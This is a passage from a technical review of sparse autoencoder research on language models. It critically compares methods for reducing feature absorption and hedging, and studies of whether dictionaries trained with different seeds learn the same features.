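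The cosine weight is more important than it appears from the guarantee. In the example, it makes the penalty exactly zero for the clean code and positive for any absorption. This depends on the parent and child features being orthogonal in the network. If their directions overlap, the penalty is positive even for the clean code, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that C2R may suppress distinct features with moderately similar directions.

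The weight also makes C2R partly an orthogonality penalty, since training can lower the penalty by separating the directions as well as by reducing the activations. OrtSAE separates similar directions regardless of how active their latents are, whereas C2R pushes them apart harder as the two latents' activations grow. Jin and colleagues argue that this protects rare latents that are still developing. But the push depends on the sum of the two norms, so a rare latent whose nearest neighbour fires often still receives most of it.

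### Results against OrtSAE and Matryoshka SAEs

Jin and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens of web text. They added C2R to BatchTopK and adopted OrtSAE's shortcuts, which compare latents within random chunks on every fifth step. At $K = 100$ they repeated the training with five seeds. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals:

| SAE | KL score | Mean nearest-neighbour cosine | Absorption rate | Main latents per letter |
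|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.9621 ± 0.0006 | 0.333 | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 1.10 ± 0.07 |
| Matryoshka | 0.9597 ± 0.0008 | 0.187 | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 1.07 ± 0.04 |
| OrtSAE | 0.9615 ± 0.0006 | 0.104 | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 1.06 ± 0.02 |
| C2R | 0.9628 ± 0.0004 | 0.099 | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 1.04 ± 0.02 |

The KL score measures how closely the language model's predictions from reconstructed activations match its original ones. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the reconstruction does no better than setting the activations to zero. C2R reduced absorption by about two thirds relative to BatchTopK without a measurable loss on this score. The Matryoshka SAE's absorption rate was little more than half of C2R's, although the paper's text credits C2R with the lowest rate.

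C2R had a lower absorption rate than OrtSAE, but the difference is smaller than the uncertainty in this test. It is more credible because C2R also had the lower rate in single runs on layer 20 of Gemma, on two larger language models, with twice as much training text, and with text from a different collection. Tuning may explain part of the gap, since Jin and colleagues report sweeping C2R's coefficient but not OrtSAE's.

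The larger models each have 8 billion parameters. On layer 20 of Llama-3-8B, absorption was 0.147 with BatchTopK, 0.098 with OrtSAE, 0.041 with C2R and 0.035 with Matryoshka, and the KL scores were nearly equal. On Qwen3-8B, C2R had the lowest absorption, 0.0018, but BatchTopK's was only 0.0074. All four SAEs also had the same number of main latents per letter, so the spelling test could hardly distinguish them. C2R lowered the KL score on this model from 0.9889 to 0.9874, leaving about 14 per cent more of the divergence unrecovered.

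Jin and colleagues rank Matryoshka SAEs separately because these SAEs lose reconstruction quality. Their data support this on layer 12 of Gemma, but on layer 20 the Matryoshka SAE tied with C2R for the best KL score, at 0.9727. Korznikov and colleagues found a larger loss on layer 20 when they measured explained variance, which the C2R comparison does not include.

### Do the activations or the directions do the work?

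Raising C2R's coefficient reduced both overlap and absorption, but not at the same rate:

| Coefficient | KL score | Mean nearest-neighbour cosine | Absorption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (BatchTopK) | 0.9598 | 0.332 | 0.199 |
| 0.1 | 0.9629 | 0.294 | 0.193 |
| 0.5 | 0.9638 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| 1 | 0.9633 | 0.168 | 0.135 |
| 5 | 0.9629 | 0.099 | 0.059 |
| 10 | 0.9521 | 0.078 | 0.043 |

At a coefficient of 1, the mean cosine was already below that of the Matryoshka SAE in the five-seed test, but absorption was almost four times as high. Jin and colleagues chose 5 as the strongest setting that did not harm reconstruction. At 10, the mean cosine fell below the 0.09 expected for random directions and the unrecovered divergence rose by 29 per cent.

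Two ablations each removed one part of the C2R penalty. Applying it to all pairs of latents instead of nearest neighbours lowered absorption to 0.026, but also lowered the KL score to 0.944 and raised the mean cosine to 0.57. Without the cosine weight, absorption was 0.052, the KL score only 0.844 and the mean cosine 0.43. This variant left four times as much divergence unrecovered as full C2R, so a dictionary can be badly damaged even when its absorption rate is low.

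The version without the cosine weight is the closest test of whether activations alone are enough. Its penalty on batch norms can reduce absorption, but it harms reconstruction when it applies to unrelated latents as strongly as to redundant ones. The opposite test, which is missing, would keep the weight's effect on directions and block the penalty's direct effect on activations. If absorption fell just as far, C2R would be mainly a rescaled orthogonality penalty.

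Combining C2R with other SAEs gives an indirect answer. Adding C2R to a TopK SAE reduced absorption from 0.268 to 0.075, while adding it to OrtSAE reduced absorption only from 0.061 to 0.052. This suggests that the two penalties have much of the same effect, though adding C2R to OrtSAE also lowered the mean cosine from 0.105 to 0.066.

They differ more in their share of dead latents. In Jin and colleagues' runs, 4.61 per cent of OrtSAE's latents (about 3,000) were dead, compared with 0.90 per cent for C2R and 0.06 per cent for BatchTopK. Dead latents could account for up to half of the 5,900 latents that Korznikov and colleagues counted as unique, if their SAE had a similar share.

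### Adding noise to the input

Denoising training leaves the activations free and makes the SAE's task harder. Pan and colleagues use dropout, which randomly sets some coordinates of the activation vector to zero. The SAE must reconstruct the original vector from the damaged one as well as from the intact one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{noisy}}\|_2^2$$

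plus the usual auxiliary term, where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{noisy}}$ is the reconstruction from the damaged vector.

A plausible reason for this to reduce duplication is that noise makes close neighbours interchangeable. Suppose a vector in $d$ dimensions contains $K$ nearly orthogonal features at strength 1, and dropout removes a share $p$ of the coordinates and scales up the rest. If two directions have a cosine of $c$ and the vector contains the first, their dot products with it differ by about $1-c$. If the signal is spread evenly over the coordinates, the random error in this difference is as large as the difference itself when

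$$1 - c = \frac{2Kp}{(1-p)\,d}$$

For $K = 50$ in the 512 dimensions of the small language model Pythia-70m, 10 per cent dropout would blur together pairs of directions with a cosine above about 0.98, and 50 per cent dropout would do so above about 0.80. Light dropout would therefore remove the incentive for near-copies but would not affect most composites and absorbed latents.

Pan and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m and report that dropout increased feature coverage, semantic volume and effective rank. The effective ranks in their charts all lie within a few units of 81, so dropout can have raised effective rank by about 10% at most. They also report better reconstruction, which could happen if dropout frees latents that would otherwise be duplicates. The poster says that dropout does not reduce interpretability, while Pan and colleagues' abstract says that dropout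 improves it. Neither the metrics nor the reported findings cover absorption.

Researchers can also add noise earlier, to the text that the language model reads. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) replaced 30 per cent of tokens with an ellipsis and trained Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 latents on the resulting activations. At an L0 of 20, absorption fell from 13.9 to 11.5 per cent on Pythia-160m and from 9.2 to 5.4 per cent on Gemma-2-2B. At an L0 of 80, however, absorption on Gemma rose from 1.0 to 2.7 per cent. Masking half the tokens on Pythia lowered absorption further, to 10.4 per cent, but reduced explained variance from 72.2 to 69.5 per cent.

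Narayanaswamy and colleagues attribute the improvement to masking, which breaks co-occurrence by changing the context of the remaining tokens. This does not explain the result on first letters, because "short" and "starts with S" describe the same token, so a mask removes both or neither. Another possible cause is that masked positions need fewer latents. A BatchTopK limit would then leave more latents for the real tokens, and absorption usually falls as L0 rises. That would fit the larger benefit at low L0. A comparison at equal L0 on unmasked text would help distinguish these explanations.

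### Penalising correlated activations

A more direct approach is to penalise latents whose activations rise and fall together. Oursland (2026), in *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, does this in a network that has an encoder but no decoder. Each of its $m$ units outputs a number $a_j \geq 0$, interpreted as the distance between the input and a learned prototype, so 0 means a strong match. With both penalty weights at 1, as in the main experiments, the loss is

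$$-\ln\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{-a_j} \;-\; \sum_{j=1}^{m} \ln \operatorname{Var}(a_j) \;+\; \|\operatorname{Corr}(a) - I\|_F^2$$

The first term is low when at least one unit matches the input. The second prevents a unit from giving the same output for every input, because the logarithm of its variance would fall without limit. The third sums the squared correlations between different units over the batch.

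Oursland trained 64 such units on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With the matching term alone, all 64 units died. Adding the variance term kept them all alive, but the sum of their squared correlations was 1,875. Adding the decorrelation term reduced the sum to 29. There are 4,032 ordered pairs of units, so the typical correlation fell from about 0.68 to 0.08. The decorrelation term directly penalises this sum, so the drop confirms only that the optimisation works. Without the matching term the sum was 28, so that term contributed nothing to the reduction.

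Oursland also compared the network with a standard SAE of 64 latents. A linear classifier recognised digits with 93.4 per cent accuracy from the decoder-free units, 90.3 per cent from the SAE and about 92 per cent from the raw pixels. The decoder-free network reconstructed inputs much less accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.143 against 0.026 for the SAE, although it had to use its encoder weights in reverse. Oursland describes its codes as sparser because 27 per cent of its units were non-zero on a typical input, compared with 50 per cent for the SAE. But 0 means a strong match in the decoder-free network, so the other 73 per cent of its units all matched the input.

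The experiment has little bearing on large dictionaries. Both networks had far fewer units than the 784 input pixels, Oursland did not tune the SAE, and neither network took a language model's activations as input.

A decorrelation penalty in a concept dictionary would also reward absorption, as would any measure that treats joint firing as redundancy. In the toy model with one parent and one child feature, the correlation between the two latents is 0.40 if both are clean and −0.11 after full absorption. The pair's contribution to the penalty, counted in both orders, therefore falls from 0.32 to 0.03. C2R's batch norms have the opposite effect because they do not depend on whether latents fire together.

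### The cost of nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs have the lowest absorption in most of these comparisons, but the same nesting can cause another fault, called hedging. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features. Unlike in absorption, where both features have latents, one feature has none, so the SAE reduces its reconstruction error by adding part of that feature to a related latent.

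Their simplest case has one latent and the same parent and child as above. Let the latent's encoder row and decoder direction both lie at an angle $\theta$ from the parent's direction, towards the child's. If $p_{10}$ is the probability of the parent alone and $p_{11}$ that of both, the expected squared error without a bias term is

$$p_{10}\sin^2\theta + p_{11}(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

which is lowest when $\tan 2\theta = 2p_{11}/p_{10}$. With $p_{10} = 0.20$ and $p_{11} = 0.05$, the best angle is 13 degrees, not 0, and the error falls from 0.050 to 0.038. The latent then contains the child at about a quarter of the parent's strength, which is also what Chanin and colleagues found in the trained SAE.

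A stronger L1 penalty did not help, because the child occurs only with the parent and the mixed latent fires no more often than a clean one. Hedging also occurs without a hierarchy. The latent acquired a negative component of the second feature when the two features were anti-correlated, but was clean when they were independent. With two latents, the SAE recovered both features in the correlated and anti-correlated cases.

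Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in real SAEs by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE, then training both the original and the enlarged version on the same 250 million additional tokens. If the old latents contained parts of features that now had their own latents, the old latents' directions should change along those of the new latents. The hedging score is the size of this change minus the size of the change along 64 random directions. On Gemma-2-2B, the score was much higher for SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still above zero at 65,536.

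The random control may be too lenient, because trained latents lie where the activations vary most, and old latents would tend to move in those directions even without hedging. The score also does not distinguish gaining a component from losing one. In a more specific case study, Chanin and colleagues added a single latent to an SAE of 8,192, and the new latent came to fire on links to style sheets in HTML. The old latent that lost the largest component of the new direction was one for "rel", the HTML attribute used in such links.

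The first group of a Matryoshka SAE must reconstruct the input on its own, so training favours hedging in it, as in other narrow SAEs. The earlier calculation of why nesting discourages absorption assumed that the parent latent kept its clean direction. If that direction can change, mixing in some of the child lowers the first group's loss. Hedging may therefore contribute to the Matryoshka SAE's mean cosine of 0.19 in the C2R comparison, since a parent latent tilted by 13 degrees has a cosine of 0.23 with a clean child. The absorption test would not detect this, because a hedged latent still fires on all its cases. Jin and colleagues did not measure hedging in any of the SAEs.

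Chanin and colleagues propose weighting each nested group's reconstruction term separately in the loss. Hedging adds a positive child component to the parent's encoder row and absorption adds a negative one, so a suitable weight can make the two components cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner group gave an almost perfect dictionary, though training started from the correct solution. When the children's probabilities were 0.02, 0.2 and 0.5, no single weight worked for all three. The best compromise left slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging of the most common one.

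The experiments on Gemma-2-2B used ten seeds per setting and five nested groups of 128 to 32,768 latents. Each group's weight was a fixed multiple of the next larger group's, where a multiple of 0 gives an ordinary SAE and 1 gives a standard Matryoshka SAE. A multiple of about 0.75 gave better results than either on feature splitting and on classification from single latents, and absorption remained low.

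## Do repeated trainings find the same features?

Repeated trainings find only some of the same features. When researchers train an SAE several times on the same activations, changing only the random seed, between 3 and about 80 per cent of the latents from one run reappear in the others. The figure depends on the type of SAE, how many latents are active at once and what counts as a match. "Stability" here means agreement across seeds, except where a comparison varies the amount of training data or the size of the dictionary.

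### Matching two dictionaries

An SAE's latents have no natural order, so researchers first have to decide which latent of one run corresponds to which latent of another. The simplest method takes each latent of run A and looks for the most similar decoder direction in run B. If $\mathbf{a}_i$ and $\mathbf{b}_j$ are the two runs' decoder directions, each of length 1, the mean maximum cosine is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j \cos(\mathbf{a}_i, \mathbf{b}_j)$$

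Several latents of A may choose the same latent of B. One-to-one matching forbids this. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the pairing $\pi$ with the highest total similarity. *Position* recommends the average over this pairing as a standard metric, under the name pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC):

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{m}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{m} |\cos(\mathbf{a}_i, \mathbf{b}_{\pi(i)})|$$

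Suppose runs A and B each have two latents. Both of A's latents have high cosines with B's first latent (0.95 and 0.94) and a cosine of 0.1 with B's second. The mean maximum cosine from A to B is 0.945, so the runs seem to agree. One-to-one matching has to pair one of A's latents with B's second, which gives a PW-MCC of (0.95 + 0.1)/2 = 0.525. The mean maximum cosine from B to A is also 0.525, so researchers can detect the mismatch with this simpler metric if they compute it in both directions.

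Researchers also report the share of latents whose cosine similarity to their match exceeds a threshold, usually 0.7. In the example, half of A's latents pass under one-to-one matching. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) uses a stricter condition. It matches encoder rows and decoder directions separately, and counts a latent as shared only if both matchings pair it with the same counterpart and both cosines reach 0.7.

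In large dictionaries, one-to-one and nearest-neighbour matching give almost the same answer. Paulo and Belrose found that the choice between them barely changed the shared fraction. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the latents matched by the two methods overlapped by 98 per cent. Near-duplicates like those in the example are evidently uncommon in practice.

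These averages would also be above zero for random directions. The mean maximum cosine between two random sets of 16,384 directions would be about 0.14 in 768 dimensions, and much higher in small spaces. Most published figures may also overstate agreement, because the runs see the same data in the same order. Reshuffling the data between runs would probably change more of an SAE's latents.

### Why one study finds 30 per cent and another 0.80

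Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the outputs of feedforward layers in several language models. Two runs with different random seeds shared 30 per cent of their latents on Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 latents per SAE, and 42 per cent on the much smaller Pythia-160M, with 32,768. The share of unmatched latents fell slowly as more runs were added. After nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of a run's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

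*Position* reports a PW-MCC of 0.80 for TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M, and concludes that high consistency is attainable. PW-MCC is an average cosine over matched pairs, so this result and a shared fraction of 30 per cent are more compatible than they may seem. If 30 per cent of the pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the rest 0.65, the shared fraction would be 30 per cent and the PW-MCC 0.74.

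The choice of metric does not explain the whole gap. Paulo and Belrose's cosines formed a high cluster and a low cluster instead of gathering just under the threshold. On Pythia-160M, alignment averaged 0.72 for latents whose encoder and decoder matchings agreed and 0.33 for the others, so the average over the dictionary was below 0.72. A metric with a threshold can also give a high figure. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2. The average latent had a decoder match of at least 0.7 in about 75 per cent of the other runs.

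Several differences in the set-ups could account for the rest of the gap. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder rows to match, and they used feedforward outputs, whereas the two studies with higher figures used the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output. The 0.80 is also a best case, because *Position* tried several settings for each SAE type and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC. The difference in training length should instead narrow the gap, because Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increases overlap, and they trained on 8 billion tokens, compared with 500 million for *Position*.

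Dictionary size is a less certain explanation. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap on Pythia-160M fell as the dictionary grew. Gerasimov and colleagues quadrupled the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents and measured the share of latents that reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs. That share barely changed on layer 7 of GPT-2 (45 to 43 per cent), rose from 42 to 63 per cent on layer 4 of Pythia-160M, and fell from 51 to 32 per cent on layer 7 of the same network. No study has varied these factors one at a time to explain the gap between the 30 per cent and 0.80 results.

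### The number of active latents and the type of SAE

The effect of L0 is more regular. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70m, using three seeds for each value of $K$. After a billion tokens, 64 per cent of latents had a match in both other runs at $K = 64$, 56 per cent at $K = 128$ and 3 per cent at $K = 256$. Dead latents explain part of the drop, since only 21 per cent of latents at $K = 256$ fired often enough to count as live, but only about 16 per cent of the live latents were stable. At this $K$, the number of active latents is half the dimension of the activations, so sparsity rules out few solutions and different seeds can settle on different ones.

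Gerasimov and colleagues compared types of SAE, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95 per cent of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 per cent. JumpReLU, one of the types they tested, gives each latent a learned threshold below which it stays off.

| SAE | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
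|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The L1 SAEs are the most consistent, and Paulo and Belrose also found L1 SAEs more consistent than TopK SAEs on GPT-2. Worse reconstruction does not fully explain the advantage. One L1 SAE needs 91 active latents to explain almost the same variance as a TopK SAE does with 32, but 76 per cent of its latents are stable, compared with 62 per cent of the TopK SAE's.

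*Position* ranks the types in the opposite order, with TopK and BatchTopK highest and the standard L1 SAE lower. Rarely firing latents may be the reason. The standard SAE on Pythia-160M had many latents that almost never fired, and these contributed little to its PW-MCC. Such latents receive little training, so their directions may stay close to their random starting points. Comparing only live latents would show whether the penalty or the inactive latents lowered the score.

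### When should two runs agree?

*Position* also gives a theoretical reason to expect consistency from TopK SAEs. A dictionary satisfies the spark condition if two different codes with at most $K$ active latents never produce the same activation vector. Under a uniqueness theorem from sparse coding, two dictionaries that satisfy this condition are the same up to the order and scaling of their directions if both exactly reconstruct a sufficiently varied set of activation vectors with at most $K$ active latents per vector. TopK enforces the limit on active latents, and training reduces the reconstruction error.

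Real SAEs are far from these conditions. Their reconstruction error is never zero, and training may stop at a local optimum. The theorem's sufficient number of examples is also enormous:

$$n = K\binom{m}{K}^2$$

With 16,384 latents and $K = 20$, this is about $10^{133}$. A smaller set might be enough, but the theorem does not guarantee it. The argument makes it plausible that a unique answer exists, but does not establish whether training finds it.

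*Position* also tests SAEs on synthetic data, where the true features are known. It compares PW-MCC with the ground-truth MCC, which matches a learned dictionary against the true one in the same way. In the first test, each of 50,000 data points combined three of 16 features in eight dimensions, and the SAE had exactly 16 latents. TopK reached a ground-truth MCC of 0.97 and a standard SAE 0.63. Random directions would score about 0.6 in a space this small, so the standard SAE had apparently learned almost nothing, and its low score is weak evidence about its consistency in larger models.

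Giving the SAE the wrong number of latents reduced agreement between runs. With 160 latents for 80 features, the learned dictionaries had an MCC of 0.95 with the ground truth but only 0.77 with each other (PW-MCC). Surplus latents can duplicate or approximate any of the true features, and which ones they do varies between seeds. With 80 latents for 800 features, the ground-truth MCC was 0.75 and the PW-MCC 0.60, because no run could represent every feature and different runs learned different subsets.

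Real features also vary greatly in frequency, and an SAE does not divide its latents evenly between common and rare ones. *Position* simulated this with ten groups of 80 features, where each group's frequency was inversely proportional to its rank. The number of latents a group received grew roughly as its frequency to the power 1.4. With 80 latents in total, the most common group would get about 38 and the rarest would get one or two. A single dictionary can therefore have too few latents for rare concepts even when it has enough, or more than enough, for common ones.

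The pattern on Pythia-160M fits this account. Matched latents that fired fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for those that fired more than 26,700 times. But frequency only weakly predicts whether a latent will reappear. Lim and colleagues measured how well frequency alone ranks stable latents above unstable ones, and it scored 0.61, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

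### Crowded latents reappear more often

Crowding, the mean cosine between a latent and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, was a better predictor. It scored 0.82 alone, and a classifier with six statistics from a single run scored 0.87. Latents in crowded regions were more stable than isolated ones. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, reasoning that every training run would have to find an isolated direction but could divide up a crowded region in many ways.

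Lim and colleagues tested whether a crowded latent finds a match merely because the other dictionary is crowded in the same place. They rotated the second dictionary at random, which preserves its internal angles but destroys any correspondence, and crowding then predicted the best-matched latents no better than chance. They also compared activations and found that stable latents and their matches fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03.

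This result complicates the idea that redundancy causes inconsistency. Orthogonality penalties such as OrtSAE's reduce the kind of crowding that correlates with stability. They do not necessarily make latents less stable, because crowding may only mark regions where the network represents many related concepts and every seed places latents. But researchers cannot infer consistency from a low mean cosine similarity and have to measure it across several seeds.

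### Unstable latents, shared subspaces

A latent that fails to reappear in a second run may be noise, or the second run may have learned different directions for the same part of activation space. Suppose run A learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and run B learns (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. Both sets are orthogonal and span the same three-dimensional subspace, but no direction in one has a cosine above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so no latents match at a threshold of 0.7.

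Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this pattern in their 96 SAEs on GPT-2. For latent $i$ they estimated the reappearance probability

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other runs with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 to latent } i}{95}$$

Many latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

The unstable latents mattered much less to the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off randomly chosen stable latents and, separately, four times as many unstable ones. Unstable latents fire on about 0.18 per cent of tokens and stable latents on 0.44 per cent, so the unstable set was active about 1.6 times as often in total. But removing it barely changed explained variance, while removing the stable set caused a much larger drop. The effects on GPT-2's next-token predictions followed a similar pattern. The unstable latents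 were also more likely to respond to surface patterns, such as word fragments, and less likely to respond to phrases or grammatical roles.

As a group, though, the unstable latents were reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions of variation among one run's unstable decoder directions accounted for nearly as much of another run's unstable directions as of the first run's. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one run also worked almost as well on another.

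The unstable directions occupy a larger subspace than the word may suggest. They had an effective rank of 59 to 65 per cent of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable directions. Any subspace of 450 dimensions captures, on average, 59 per cent of a random direction, so the overlap is informative only to the extent that it exceeds this level. Knowing that a latent lies in such a large subspace also gives little information about its meaning.

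A synthetic model shows that the proposed mechanism can work. It had 80 features pointing in general directions of a 32-dimensional space and another 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the first 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but each latent for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, even though the runs agreed on the plane. Twenty features in two dimensions are much more crowded than anything observed in GPT-2, so Gerasimov and colleagues present the model as evidence for one cause of instability and do not claim that it accounts for every unstable latent.

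They also repeated the experiment on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Most latents did not reappear across seeds, although a language model could still write descriptions that predicted where many of them fired. Agreement across seeds thus reflects something the network learned, but a latent can have a plausible description without doing so.

### Does more data help?

More training increases agreement, but the gains diminish. On GPT-2, the unstable share fell early in training and levelled off at about 8 per cent by 10 billion tokens, while the stable share was still rising slowly. In Lim and colleagues' SAEs with $K = 64$, among latents that were clearly stable or clearly unstable, the stable share rose from 15 per cent at 50 million tokens to 76 per cent at 1 billion.

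Reconstruction improves with much less training data than agreement between SAEs. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, even the SAE trained on 5 million tokens came within 0.007 of the reference on a score from 0 to 1 for how well the reconstruction preserves the network's predictions. Several other benchmark scores showed no steady improvement with more data. However, by Paulo and Belrose's criterion, the SAE shared only 2 per cent of its latents with the reference at 5 million tokens, 17 per cent at 25 million and 29 per cent at 50 million. At 50 million tokens, the shared proportion was 18 per cent on Qwen3-8B and 15 per cent on Pythia-160M. An SAE can therefore do well on standard tests even though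 most of its latents would look different after longer training.

The comparison varies the amount of data rather than the seed, and the runs may have started from the same random values. In two of three examples that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched latents have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be extremely unlikely if the runs were independent. A shared start would also weaken their claim that runs produce recognisable counterparts before their exact directions match. At 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder matchings gave the same counterpart in 67 per cent of cases, but two latents that began as copies could still be matched after learning different things. One of the examples with a matching index pairs a latent for the word "average" with one for mathematical formatting.

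It is also unclear whether data or training time made the difference. Ghosh and colleagues say that they kept the number of optimisation steps fixed, but also that they used each activation vector once. With batches of 2,048, a single pass would take about 2,400 steps at 5 million tokens and 244,000 at 500 million, so the smaller runs would have had little time to move away from their starting values.

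They also prove that, as the total amount of data grows, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of it converges to the same dictionary as one trained on all of it. The proof assumes that training approaches the best solution and that this solution is unique, so it provides no evidence on whether a unique solution exists.

### Latents that persist as the dictionary grows

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the most developed case for uniqueness in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of at most $K$ of $M$ atomic features, with directions spaced well enough that the features can be read back. Under a further condition, they prove that no other dictionary describes the vectors exactly with fewer than $K$ active features, and that any dictionary with fewer than $M$ directions needs at least $2K$ active features for some inputs.

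The theorem also requires every set of $K$ features to occur together, with strengths that vary freely. This excludes the composites that are a problem in real SAEs, because a "red square" latent can replace "red" and "square" only where their strengths keep a fixed ratio. The condition fails in Chanin and colleagues' toy model of absorption, where every active feature has a strength of 1. How far the theorem applies to a language model depends on how much its features vary in strength.

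A second result covers dictionaries that are too small. If $K$ is chosen well, a larger SAE should recover more of the atoms, starting with the most common. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and coins one word for the two together. To describe a tree elsewhere, that person would need a second word for the absence of a pavement, and could just as well have used separate words for "tree" and "pavement" from the start.

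The theory predicts that latents in a small SAE should persist in every larger one. To test this, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which convert a whole text into one vector. In the SAEs with about 4,000 latents, roughly 70 per cent had a match in every larger size. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their latents, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* calls the growth of this persistent set the stability principle. It also reports latents shared between embedding models.

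Peng and colleagues also predict that general concepts lost through splitting will return when the dictionary is large enough. In hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species, SAEs recovered each level best at one of the two largest dictionary sizes. Some parent concepts became harder to find at intermediate sizes and then reappeared. This seems to conflict with Karvonen and colleagues' finding that absorption usually rises with dictionary size. The different networks or the choice of $K$, on which the theory depends, could explain the conflict.

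Persistent latents are reasonable candidates for atomic features, but their persistence does not prove that they are atomic. SAEs of different sizes share a training objective and, in this test, their data, so they could repeatedly find the same frequent pattern even if the network does not use it as a unit. The agreement between SAEs trained on different texts is better evidence, although common patterns of English would appear in all the texts. About 30 per cent of the latents in the smaller SAEs did not persist.

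### A defect, or no unique answer?

*Position* argues that inconsistency is a defect that researchers should measure and reduce. If each training run produces a new dictionary, researchers have to describe its latents all over again, and others cannot replicate a finding about a particular latent. According to the paper, one run may be enough for exploration, but claims about causes or safety need a stated level of stability, and an explanation of a larger mechanism is suspect if its parts change from run to run.

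Paulo and Belrose instead regard an SAE's latents as one useful way to divide activation space, without claiming that they are the complete list of features the network uses. The training loss has many local optima, and in their experiments the solutions became less alike as the dictionaries grew. *Position* replies that even a pragmatic decomposition is more useful if its parts are stable.

Runs can also recover the true features well and still disagree with one another, as they did in the synthetic test with surplus latents. Conversely, runs can agree perfectly on features that are partly wrong. If every seed reached full absorption in Chanin and colleagues' four-feature model, PW-MCC would be 1, but the match with the true features would be only 0.93. A high PW-MCC therefore does not rule out absorption.

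On the same GPT-2 activations, almost 10 per cent of a TopK SAE's latents were unstable but only 0.3 per cent of an L1 SAE's, so dictionaries trained on this network need not be unstable. This is encouraging for anyone who sees inconsistency as a defect, and the remaining problem is that the L1 SAE explains less variance. But if several sets of directions describe a subspace equally well, a penalty that always selects the same set is only a convention for choosing among them, and agreement between seeds would not show that the network uses those directions.

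## What makes a dictionary more reproducible?

Ordinary SAE training leaves many choices to chance, so researchers have tried to make runs with different random seeds agree by adding a penalty, a constraint or a common starting point. In this section, "stability" means agreement across seeds. If the procedure links the runs, for instance by comparing them during training, their agreement is weaker evidence that the directions come from the network.

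### Training several SAEs together

Mutual feature regularisation (MFR) trains several SAEs in parallel on the same data and penalises differences between their dictionaries. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, add this term to the loss of $N$ SAEs:

$$\frac{\alpha}{\binom{N}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \Big(1 - \mathrm{MMCS}\big(W^{(i)}, W^{(j)}\big)\Big)$$

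MMCS is the mean maximum cosine similarity between two dictionaries, $W^{(i)}$ holds the directions of SAE $i$, and $\alpha$ is the penalty's weight. All the SAEs are TopK SAEs, and each latent uses one vector as both its encoder row and its decoder direction.

The method assumes that a latent is more likely to match a true feature if several SAEs learn it. To test this, Marks and colleagues created 100 million vectors from 512 known features in 256 dimensions and trained two ordinary SAEs on them, each with 512 latents and $K = 36$. The more closely a latent resembled its counterpart in the other SAE, the more closely it tended to resemble a true feature (correlation 0.625).

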